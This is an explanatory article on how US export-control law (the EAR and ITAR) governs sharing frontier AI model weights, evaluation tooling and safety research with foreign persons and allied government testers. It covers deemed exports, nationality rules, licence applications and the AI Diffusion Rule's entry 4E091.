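# Foreign-person access controls on frontier AI model weights, evaluation tools and safety research among allied states

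## What is being controlled, and who counts as a foreign person

Export controls are a government's rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may pass to foreigners, and on what terms. A tester at a British government institute might ask an American AI company for its newest model before public release, with the safeguards off. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and she can't measure how much the model could help a weapon-maker if it refuses her first question. If the company is willing to provide the model, which law decides whether she may have it?

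US export law mostly governs this case. British rules also bind her, but the company and the model are both American, so the company has to know whether US law allows the export. Naming US export law is not specific enough, because it has two regimes that work differently and the item being exported could be any of four things.

### Four things she might receive

The most she could ask for is the model weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Together with the code to run them, they reproduce the model's behaviour. With a copy, she could run the model on the institute's own computers for as long as she liked, without anyone at the company seeing what she typed. She could train it further, which is one way to remove any refusals the company had left in. She could also copy the file again or lose it, and the company has no way to recall weights once someone else has them.

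Remote access gives her less, because the model stays on the company's servers. She sends inputs and receives outputs, and the company can keep a log and close the account. An analysis in the National Law Review treats this as the structural difference between the American and Chinese industries: customers reach the leading US models through programming interfaces that the developer can condition or cut off, while anyone can download the leading Chinese models and host them anywhere. The tester's request doesn't specify which kind of access she gets. The company can switch off its filters on its own servers and give her a login, or it can send her the file. She could ask the model the same questions either way, but the company keeps control over her later use only if it gives her a login.

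Evaluation tooling is the software, test sets, simulated environments and grading methods used to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Someone with a company's tooling could rerun its measurements to check the results, or run the same tests on another company's model. Plenty of this material is harmless and already public. The AI Security Institute, the British body that does this sort of testing, lists Inspect among its open-source tools on its *About* page. A test of whether a model can help with a nerve agent is more sensitive, because the people who create it need to know the right answers.

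The last item is safety research, meaning findings and methods on how to make models behave and on how their safeguards fail. It might reach her as a draft paper, a set of slides or a phone call. She could use it to judge whether the company's protections work, and perhaps to suggest better ones. A description of how a filter fails also shows how to get past it, so unpublished work can be sensitive even when no model is transferred.

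The risk does not fall steadily from the first of these to the last. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on foreign employees at American AI companies, points out that a model's outputs can in some cases be export-controlled information, whatever the status of the model. A pre-release chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could therefore give a tester who holds no weights information that US law restricts.

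### The two American regimes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which deal mainly with commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. The regulations cover "items", which BIS defines as "commodities, software, and technology". A file of model weights could plausibly fit at least one of those categories, but a login fits less clearly because it lets someone use the model without receiving a copy of it.

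Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company determines whether an export needs a licence by asking what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The company first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are labelled EAR99, and many of them need no licence. For a listed item, the company uses the code to consult a chart of countries, where an X means that this type of item needs a licence for that destination. The company also checks the recipient against government lists of people and firms with whom exporters may not deal freely. Finally, it checks the intended use, because an item that needs no licence for most uses may need one if the exporter knows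 that it will serve a weapons programme.

If the export needs a licence, the company can apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for one or look for a licence exception, a standing permission in the regulations for anyone who meets certain conditions. Only "a relatively small percentage" of exports under the EAR require an application, according to BIS's overview of the regulations. But a change in any of the facts can change whether a licence is needed, according to an exporters' FAQ from Kansas State University. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export-promotion arm, warns exporters against assuming that a destination such as Britain is safe or that a file sent over the internet doesn't count as an export.

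The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. They cover items on the US Munitions List, a catalogue of weapons and military equipment (the law calls them defence articles) and of related technical data, meaning the information someone needs to design, make, operate or repair such an article. Sending anything on the list to almost any foreign country or foreign person requires the State Department's approval or a specific exemption, and a friendly destination helps much less than it does under the EAR. The ITAR also cover help and explanation. A company may perform a defence service or disclose technical data under a standard type of contract that the Department of State (2024) calls a technical assistance agreement, which the department's export-licensing office must approve first.

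A general-purpose model that a company built for sale appears to fall under the Commerce Department's EAR, but the ITAR could still apply to the tester's request because of what the model produces. According to Just Security, a lab can't always know in advance whether an output will be "technology" under the EAR or technical data under the ITAR. This hardly matters for most users, who never ask for either. But the tester's job is to ask for such material, and she is more likely to get it with the safeguards off.

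### Foreign persons and foreign places

Both regimes depend on the term "foreign person". The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition in the EAR covers any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under an immigration statute. Protected individuals include refugees and people who hold asylum, according to the University of Washington's *Protected Person* page. The definition also covers foreign governments and their agencies, international organisations, and companies not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States. The Department of State's ITAR definition is almost identical in wording. It doesn't mention citizens, but the immigration statute includes them in its list of protected individuals.

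By this definition the tester is a foreign person, and so is the institute that employs her, because it is an agency of a foreign government. A colleague with an American passport is not, but hiring Americans would not change the institute's own status. A British company's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware is not a foreign person either, though its British staff on work visas are.

The definition of a foreign person does not distinguish between allies and rivals, so a British civil servant and a Chinese one are foreign persons in the same sense. Any better treatment for the British one has to come from the country chart, an exception or exemption, or the terms of a licence.

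A control on a destination depends on where an item ends up, while a control on a person depends on who gets to see it, wherever they are. American law uses both. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for export control, "export" includes both sending an item out of the country in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

Sending controlled material abroad and showing it to a foreign person can each be an export on their own. If the company sends its weights from California to an American employee who lives in London, that is an export because the file has left the country, even though no foreigner has seen it. If a colleague at the California office shows controlled source code to a British engineer working there on a visa, that is also an export, even though nothing has left the building. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it counts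 as an export to her country of nationality. Boston College's *Key Definitions* sets out how the two regimes differ on which nationality counts when someone has held several. If the engineer later gets a green card, her colleague can show her the same code without an export taking place.

The second kind of control, on access by foreign persons, is a minor nuisance for most manufacturers but affects the core work of AI companies. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States as of July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who are foreign persons is presumably a good deal lower, since many of these researchers will have become citizens or permanent residents and some were Americans who had studied abroad. Nobody has published figures for individual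 companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used both kinds of control at once. For eighteen days it required a licence before two models from the AI company Anthropic could go to any foreign destination or to any foreign person anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic.

### Who the testers are

The British institute in the example is modelled by a real one, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to *Our First Year*, by its then director, Ilott, and its technology chief, Leung, it began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name on 14 February 2025. It has belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, since a reorganisation in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). It has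 more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release. It also advises allied governments, which may matter for export control because a licence to show something to Britain does not automatically allow Britain to show it to anyone else. At the start of December 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

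The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Like BIS, it is part of the Commerce Department, but it sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and issues no export licences. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its remit as of June 2025 was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. By October 2026 it had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its allocation at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that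 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI still has one large advantage over AISI. As part of the federal government, it is not a foreign person, so an American company can give it a model in the United States without making an export, provided that no foreign national on its staff has access. Giving AISI the same model for the same test would raise the question of whether a license is needed.

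### Which allies

People who want to make things easier for the British tester usually say allied states should get better terms, but "allied" has no single meaning in export law. At least four groupings come up in the discussion, and belonging to one does not bring the legal effects of another.

| Grouping | Members | What it is | What it does for exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | An intelligence-sharing arrangement between governments | Gives a private company no permission to export anything |
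| AUKUS | Australia, UK, US | A security partnership | Both US regimes have special terms for transfers among the three |
| NATO | 32 states in Europe and North America | A mutual-defence treaty | No general exemption, though particular US provisions name its members |
| European Union | 27 states | A political and economic union with its own law | Has a common regulation on dual-use exports; the US country chart lists members one by one |

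Britain belongs to Five Eyes, AUKUS and NATO but not to the EU. If the tester worked in Paris, her government would be in NATO and the EU but wouldn't qualify for the AUKUS terms. If she worked in Wellington, her government would belong only to Five Eyes, which would help it exchange intelligence with Washington but wouldn't get her a copy of the model.

American regulators also draw up their own lists. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule for the weights of advanced closed models, but said in May that it would not enforce it. The rule set a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence outside what the National Law Review called "a short list of allied countries". The list included Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which belong to none of the four groupings, but not Poland, which belongs to both NATO and the EU.

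## How a release to a foreign person becomes an export

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company opens a file while a British colleague on a work visa looks over her shoulder. Whether she has made an export depends on what the file is, what he could learn from it, and which country the law assigns him to. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines exports under the EAR, sets out the test. She has to apply its steps in order, because the later ones matter only if the earlier ones cover the file.

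### From an open file to an export

The file must first be "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. BIS has jurisdiction over everything in the United States, and everything of American origin anywhere in the world, unless an exclusion applies. The exclusions cover items that another department exclusively controls, such as defence articles under the ITAR. They also cover published information, the results of fundamental research and the content of university catalogue courses.

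Foreign work can fall under the EAR as well. If researchers at the British institute include controlled American technology in a paper, the paper stays outside the EAR only if the American part makes up no more than 25 percent of its value. The limit is 10 percent if the paper is going to one of a few heavily restricted countries. Before relying on either figure, the researchers must send BIS a report explaining their valuation and wait thirty days in case it objects. These rules suit a machine with American parts better than a research finding, because it's hard to say what share of a finding's market value comes from one borrowed method.

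Next, the file must contain technology or source code. Technology is, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is a program in the form that people write and read, while object code is the compiled form that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, so the engineer's company can let a foreign colleague run a compiled program in its California office without making an export to him. If he takes the same program to London on a laptop, that is an export, because the rule on items leaving the country covers every kind of item.

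There must also be a "release", which happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges either with a foreign person in speech or writing. Boston College gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. An inspection that reveals neither doesn't count, so letting a foreign visitor walk past a rack of servers is probably not a release, though having an engineer explain to them how the servers work may be.

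The EAR has a separate provision for passwords, decryption keys and similar credentials, which it calls "access information". Giving a colleague a password, knowing that he will use it to open controlled code he is not authorised to see, requires the same authorisation as sending him the code. Using a credential to release technology to oneself also requires authorisation. Software licence keys carry the same controls as the software they unlock.

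A release that meets all these conditions counts as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the engineer's company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology or code to that country, and a licence exception may still apply. The company may therefore need no licence to show a file to the British colleague, but it needs one to show the same file to a Chinese colleague.

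### Which nationality counts

Both regimes treat a release to someone who has only ever been British as an export to the United Kingdom, but they differ for people who have changed countries. BIS's *Deemed exports* page explains that the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency generally governs. Under the ITAR, *22 C.F.R. § 120.50* makes a release an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, so a citizenship still counts after she gives it up.

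| Person working in the United States | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| British citizen who has never had another nationality | Britain | Britain |
| Former Chinese citizen, since naturalised in Canada | Canada | Canada and China |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada | Canada | Canada and China |
| British citizen who later became a permanent resident of China | China | Britain and China |
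| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None, since she is not a foreign person | None |

The ITAR test most disadvantages immigrants who left a rival state and became citizens of an allied one. Just Security notes that the State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. Someone who left China as a child and has been Canadian for thirty years is still tied to China under the ITAR, whereas the EAR treats her as Canadian. The EAR test can also work against people, since it treats a Briton who settled in China as Chinese despite his passport.

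The role of country of birth is less clear. The ITAR provision refers to citizenship and residency, but the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* page advises researchers that the State Department's export-licensing office also considers country of birth. This makes no difference for someone born a citizen of that country, but an employer would be wise to ask about someone who was born there to foreign parents and never had its citizenship.

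BIS can also look beyond a person's citizenship in some cases. If the person's status is uncertain, for instance because there are signs of involvement with a missile or nuclear programme, BIS will decide which country the person has "stronger ties" to, based on family, professional, financial and employment ties. The employer has to request this, and most employers presumably have no reason to.

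### When the release happens in another country

American technology remains subject to the EAR after it reaches London. If the British institute shows it to a staff member from a third country, that is a deemed reexport to the staff member's most recent country of citizenship or residency. The institute has to get any licence required, as it would if it sent the technology to that country. An institute that hires internationally could therefore need an American licence before two colleagues in Whitehall discuss the technology.

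BIS has softened the rule considerably. In 2013 it issued guidance listing releases that do not count as deemed reexports, and it wrote that guidance into the regulations in 2016, according to BIS's *Deemed Reexport Guidance*. The organisation must itself be authorised to hold the technology, either under a licence or an exception or because no licence is required. It can then rely on any one of three provisions.

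- The simplest applies if the United States would allow the technology to go to the staff member's own country without an individual licence. The organisation has to know which country that is.
- Another covers permanent and regular employees who are nationals only of countries in Country Group A:5, a BIS list of close partners that includes Britain and Canada. The release must take place within one of those countries or the United States. A second citizenship from outside the group rules the employee out.
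- The last covers permanent and regular employees of any other nationality, in return for more checks. The organisation needs effective procedures against diversion, meaning the passing of technology to people or uses that the EAR forbids. It must also meet one of several further conditions, of which a security clearance from the host government is the most straightforward.

An employer without cleared staff can instead screen employees itself for "substantive contacts" with countries in Country Group D:5, which are under American arms embargoes. Regular travel there counts, as do a home, a salary, business relationships or continuing contact with the country's nationals. The employee signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the employer keeps its screening records for five years or the length of the person's employment, whichever is longer. BIS presumes that an employee with such contacts is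 a diversion risk unless it decides otherwise, but nationality alone does not bar anyone. British and Canadian employers can also qualify by following their governments' arrangements under the ITAR's rule on dual nationals employed abroad.

"Permanent and regular" means employment for at least a year, or a long-term contract under which the person works full time and only for that organisation. A visiting academic who spends two days a week at the institute would not qualify, so the institute could share the technology with him only if it could export it to his own country without an individual licence.

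Under the EAR, a London employer with authority to hold a piece of technology can show it to a Chinese employee whom the British government has cleared, without this counting as a reexport to China. A San Francisco employer would need a licence to show him the same technology, however thoroughly it had screened him, because these provisions apply only to releases by organisations outside the United States.

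### Encrypted transfers

BIS does not count sending, taking or storing technology or software as an export if four conditions hold. A company whose cloud provider backs up its data in Dublin, for example, makes no export if the backup meets them. The material must be unclassified and encrypted end to end. The encryption must meet the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or be at least as effective. Nobody may deliberately store the material in an arms-embargoed country, though data that only passes through one on the internet does not count as stored there.

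Encryption is end-to-end only if the data stays encrypted between the sender (or the sender's secure network within the country) and the recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. A cloud provider that holds the keys is a third party, so ordinary encrypted storage may fail the test. If these conditions are met, a foreign technician who can access the encrypted file has not received its contents.

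The exemption covers sending and storing the encrypted file, but not reading it. If a British recipient decrypts the file in London, that is a release, and a sender who supplied the key knowing this would happen needed authorisation. An American employee may also need authorisation to open the file in London, because the provision on credentials includes releases to oneself. The ITAR has its own list of exempt activities, in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, and treats the release of previously encrypted technical data as an export in itself under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*.

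### Applying for a licence

A company that needs a deemed-export licence must apply separately for each person, and BIS returns any application that names more than one. A lab that wanted to put ten Chinese researchers on a controlled project would file ten applications. Each would include copies of the researcher's passport, visa and work authorisation, a letter of explanation, a résumé, and the company's technology control plan, which contains its written procedures for who may access controlled technology.

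The letter identifies the technology by its classification number and gives the exact address where the release will take place. It describes what the researcher will do with the technology, what the company hopes to gain from his work, and whether comparable technology is available abroad. BIS warns in its guidelines that "for research purposes" is not a sufficient description of the end use. Giving more detail may be awkward for an AI lab, where a researcher's project can change in a month. The form also requires a dollar value, and BIS suggests that one dollar is enough.

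The résumé covers place of birth, every foreign citizenship and residency, education, jobs, publications and military service, with an explanation for any gap. A person's whole history can therefore influence whether the company gets a licence, even though only their latest nationality determines whether it needs one. BIS's stated policy is to approve the application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions.

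Under the standard conditions, the company reports each year on whether the employee's job or immigration status has changed. The employee certifies in writing that he understands the terms and will not pass the technology on without any authorisation the EAR requires. The company must have procedures to keep him within the licence's limits. The licence lapses if his visa or work authorisation does. If he gets a green card, the company reports that and the obligation ends.

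A company does not need an export licence to hire a foreign person, because the EAR does not regulate employment, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. It can hire someone while a licence application is pending but, as Just Security notes, must keep that person away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. Employers sponsoring H-1B and some other work visas must still tell the immigration authorities whether the person will need an export licence, according to JD Supra's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications*.

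### How long it takes

BIS can refer an application to other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by CSIS, a Washington think tank. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and then, if necessary, to a more senior one. In fiscal 2023 the first committee reviewed 614 cases and sent 45 to the second, according to BIS's *FY 2023 Annual Report*.

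The latest official figures are in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. BIS processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in calendar 2025, in an average of 62 days, up from 60 in 2024. In fiscal 2023 it processed 37,943 in an average of 38 days. It approved 85 percent of those, returned 13 percent without action and denied 2 percent. Since then, volume has fallen by about a fifth and the average wait has grown by more than half.

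BIS describes its 2025 performance as expeditious because 62 days is below the 90-day statutory benchmark, and it points to a 43-day government shutdown. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), is much more critical. It cites reports that routine applications were being held indefinitely despite the 90-day limit, and attributes major delays to the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff. An average can also hide much longer waits for difficult cases. Exporters who answered the CSIS survey reported waits far longer than the 2023 average, although most of them dealt in semiconductor-related goods.

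BIS's account of licensing for 2025 gives no separate figure for deemed exports and no breakdown by nationality, so a lab planning to hire a foreign researcher has no current official ranking of the nationalities that need these licences most. In AI, Chinese nationals are probably prominent among those who need them, because they are the largest group of foreign-trained elite researchers in the field and, according to Just Security, no licence exception comparable to those for partner countries covers them.

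### One file and two researchers

Suppose a researcher at an AI company in San Francisco was born in Iran as an Iranian citizen, later became a Canadian citizen, and has no green card. Her manager wants to show her a file containing controlled technology and then send it to her colleague in London, who has only ever held British nationality.

If the file is on the Commerce Control List, showing it to her is a deemed export to Canada, not Iran, because her Canadian citizenship is more recent. Most listed technology can go to Canada without a licence, so the manager can probably show her the file straight away. If this file does need a licence, the company applies for one, and BIS weighs the birthplace and earlier citizenship shown on her résumé.

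If the file is ITAR technical data, showing it to her is an export to both Canada and Iran. The company needs the State Department's approval, and American policy is to refuse it for Iran. In practice, she can't see the file unless she gets a green card.

Sending the file to the colleague in London is an export to Britain. Under the EAR, the company checks whether that technology needs a licence for Britain and, if so, whether an exception applies. Sending the file with end-to-end encryption would not count as an export, but the colleague has to decrypt it to read it, so the company still needs whatever authorisation a release to him requires. Under the ITAR, the company needs approval or an exemption, and the special terms for AUKUS are the obvious place to look for an exemption. It may therefore be easier to clear the colleague in London than the woman in the next room.

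The answer changes again if the London colleague, like her, was born Iranian and became a Canadian citizen. Under the EAR, the London office needs authority to hold the file in Britain, and showing him the file is a deemed reexport to Canada unless the technology could go there without an individual licence. If an individual licence is required, the provision for close partners' nationals would help only if he no longer had Iranian citizenship. Otherwise the office would have to clear or screen him. Under the ITAR, his Iranian citizenship is again an obstacle unless the office can use the rule on dual nationals employed abroad.

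### Whether nationality is the right test

The main objection is that nationality is weak evidence of whether someone will pass secrets to a foreign government. Just Security argues that the risk should be judged by a person's contacts and conduct, and that treating every foreign national as a presumptive risk would drive away researchers American labs depend on. The EAR's own rules for employers abroad partly support this. BIS already accepts a check on contacts in place of a licence when the employer is in London, and it is hard to see why it should not accept the same check in San Francisco. One possible answer is that a foreign employer must first get authority to hold the technology, which gives BIS an earlier chance to refuse, whereas an American company needs no such authority for technology it developed itself.

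The latest-nationality test also doesn't account for a person's remaining ties to other countries. A Chinese citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian under the EAR, even if his loyalties and his contacts in China stay the same. The ITAR avoids this problem by counting every citizenship, but it treats a refugee from a government much like one of that government's agents until she gets protected status or a green card.

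Releases to foreign persons are harder to police than shipments of goods, which leave records and can be inspected later. BIS reports that 1,786 of its 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 took place after shipment. A conversation in an office leaves nothing comparable to inspect, so the government depends heavily on employers to keep track of their own staff and report honestly. Even well-meaning employers make mistakes. BIS's guidelines say that companies often report "no change" when an employee's papers have expired.

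The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), has criticised the rule's application from the opposite direction to Just Security. In October 2022 BIS exempted certain deemed exports from its new licensing requirements for advanced chips, so American companies could release technology and source code related to controlled chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*). The OIG's *Management Alert* (Scott, 2023) warned BIS that this could pose a significant risk of releases to China's military.

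A year later, the Commerce Department OIG's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) examined 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS had approved over five years, and found none that broke the rules. It still concluded that BIS had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases to China. The sample offers some reassurance about the licences BIS grants, but it can't show how much technology is transferred without a licence application.

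The government argues for keeping the rule because a control on shipments alone would be easy to avoid, since someone who has learned how to make something can take that knowledge home without shipping anything. The Commerce Department OIG (2024) links the danger to China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and its military. Under that policy, even a well-intentioned employee might not be able to control how his knowledge is used after he returns. This is a reason to worry about where a person may go and who could pressure him there. Nationality is a rough guide to both, and an employer can check it from a document in a few minutes but cannot check a person's contacts as easily.

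The statute that makes these releases exports does not oblige BIS to require a licence for each one. Cremean's law-review note *AI Export Controls* (2025) stresses that the same statute limits export controls to what is necessary and requires the government to consider their effect on the American economy first. BIS used its discretion in the 2022 chip exemption, controlling the technology when it went to China but letting Chinese engineers in America work with it.

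## Whether model weights are a controlled item

An engineer needs a licence to show a foreign colleague a file of model weights only if the law controls weights. As of early December 2026, no entry on the Commerce Control List names them. One did for twenty-two months, although BIS never enforced it. Weights could still fall under another entry if they count as technology or software that it covers, but the definitions of those terms fit blueprints and computer programs better than they fit weights.

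### Technology, software or neither

The EAR define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights are numbers that a separate program reads and uses in its calculations. The same program can run many models, which makes the weights look more like data than software. But almost everything that distinguishes one model from another is in the weights, and the program is of little use without them.

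The EAR defines technology as information for developing, producing or using an item. This information can take almost any form, including formulae and tables, so a file of model weights could qualify. But it is hard to say which item the weights are information for, because the model they are used to run hardly exists apart from them, whereas a pump is separate from the blueprint used to make it.

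BIS classified model weights as technology in its one published attempt to list them. If weights are neither technology nor software, the only category left is commodities, which is an odd category for a file sent over the internet.

### The "required" test

Even if weights are technology, most of the list's technology entries would not cover them. A typical entry controls technology for the development, production or use of equipment listed elsewhere. A general note narrows this to technology "required" for those purposes, which the EAR define as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the equipment's controlled performance or function.

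Suppose BIS lists a machine tool because it cuts metal to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Instructions for correcting the tool's errors to reach that accuracy are "required" technology, but a drawing of its door is not, even though the manufacturer needs the drawing to build the machine.

A foreign engineer who has the weights of a general-purpose model might ask it how to correct those errors, and it may help him a great deal. But the same weights also help people draft contracts and learn school chemistry, so it is hard to argue that they are peculiarly responsible for a machine tool's accuracy. "Use" doesn't fit any better, because BIS reads it to require all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

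Required technology stays controlled even if it also serves uncontrolled products, so a model's generality is not a complete defence. If a lab trained a model on controlled drawings and the model could reproduce them, giving someone the weights would be much like giving them the drawings. A model trained only to design a listed component might also meet the test. But the test applies to the responsible portion of the technology, and the developer of a general-purpose model usually can't identify which of its billions of weights give it a particular ability.

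### What entry 4E091 covered

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights themselves to its list of controlled items, under a new entry, 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology). Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the entry and justified the control partly by the risk that a model could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice for chemical or biological weapons.

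ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary, quotes the entry as covering "parameters" for a model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters are the model's weights, and operations are the mathematical steps of training, including any done after the main run. This measure is useful because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been at least partly trained. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold catches fewer of the dangerous models each year.

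The threshold could also rise, because a note to the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. Whenever someone released a better open model, some closed models could cease to be controlled. The leading Chinese models are free to download, so a Chinese company's release could in principle have ended the American export control on some American weights. The exclusion was sensible, since there is little point in withholding a model when anyone can download its equal. But it was hard to apply, because the note did not name the "widely used benchmarks" on which the comparison rested, and the number of operations needed to match a model depends on who is training it. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model was below the threshold.

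The entry covered only closed weights, those the developer had not published, and BIS did not change the EAR's exclusion for published information. A lab would therefore have needed a licence to send its closed weights to a ministry in Warsaw, but not to post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them. BIS could rely on commercial self-interest to prevent most such publication, because a company that sells access to a model loses a lot by giving the model away.

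### Fine-tuned and foreign-made weights

Companies often take an open model, train it further and keep the result private. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that 4E091 covered such a model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. If the open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a company that added 3 × 10^25 would stay outside the entry, because that is less than 25 percent of the total. A company that added 8 × 10^25 would exceed both limits, and its weights would be controlled unless a published model was already as good.

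The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. It covered weights produced abroad by a "complete plant" or a major component of one, if that plant or component was subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced chips and computers. The wording seems to have been written for factories, but here the plant would be a data centre. A French company that trained a large enough closed model in Paris on American chips would have needed American permission to send the weights anywhere, even to another company in Paris.

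Neither further training nor quantisation (storing the numbers less precisely to save memory) removed foreign-made weights from the entry. If the British institute had fine-tuned a controlled model on its own machines, the result would still have been controlled.

### Technology instead of software

BIS listed model weights in group E, for technology, rather than group D, for software. The choice mattered because the deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code. People do not write or read weights as they do source code, so if BIS had listed them as software, a lab could have argued that they were closer to object code and therefore outside the rule.

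The official text shows that 4E091 applied to deemed exports, with a large exemption. It required a licence for every destination, but this requirement did "not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports" for permanent regular employees of certain entities. BIS would have had no reason to write that exemption if the entry had not covered such releases. For the exemption to apply, the employer or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the United States or one of eighteen other places, including Britain.

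Whether permanent staff needed a licence depended on where their employer was headquartered, not on their nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American lab could work with the weights without a licence, but a part-time Indian contractor or an engineer at the Californian branch of a company headquartered in Bangalore needed one. The exemption may also have covered the British tester visiting San Francisco, because it did not require her employer to be the one showing her the weights.

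The inspector general's criticism of the 2022 chip exemption applies here too. The rule let each lab decide which of its permanent staff to trust with the weights, and BIS would not have reviewed those decisions through licence applications.

### Exceptions for companies from allied countries

The same list of places governed transfers abroad. It included all of the Five Eyes but only ten of the EU's 27 members. BIS would presumptively refuse licences for recipients headquartered elsewhere. Organisations headquartered in a listed place could use a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, even for an office in an unlisted country, unless that office was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

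To use the exception for weights, the recipient had to store them in a facility that met three sets of security conditions.

- The data centre had to meet a strict American government security standard, with an outside assessor attesting to this every year. Its server areas could have no windows, and it needed either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response.
- The weights had to sit on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If someone could still extract the weights through a connection within six months, it had to be a narrow, secured interface.
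- The operator had to vet staff who could enter unescorted, and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country. Past employment with a company from such a country led to further checks.

The last condition resembles the check on contacts that BIS accepts from foreign employers more than it resembles a citizenship test. A Chinese-born engineer who had never worked in China could pass it, but a Briton who had once worked for a Chinese ministry could not.

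| Transfer of weights that met the 4E091 threshold | Result under the rule as written |
|---|---|
| An American lab in California shows them to a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff | No licence needed |
| The same lab shows them to a part-time Indian contractor | Licence needed |
| The lab sends a copy to the British institute in London | No individual licence, if the institute's storage met the security conditions |
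| The lab sends a copy to a Polish government institute in Warsaw | Licence needed, and BIS would presume refusal |
| A French company sends weights it trained in Paris on American chips to its own Warsaw office | American law applies, but no individual licence if the storage met the conditions |
| The lab publishes the weights | No licence needed |

The British tester's institute could therefore have got a copy without waiting for a licence, but it would have needed a very secure building. A login would have been much simpler. The rule's conditions for approved data-centre operators stated that giving customers access to a model through a programming interface was not prohibited.

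### From non-enforcement to removal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. GAO, the congressional watchdog, notes that some provisions had a later date; the security conditions applied from January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the new administration announced it would rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

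The formal notice took eighteen months. Meanwhile, 4E091 stayed in the regulations, and a lab that sent covered weights abroad without a licence was relying on an announcement instead of a change in the law. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the announcement was itself a rule.

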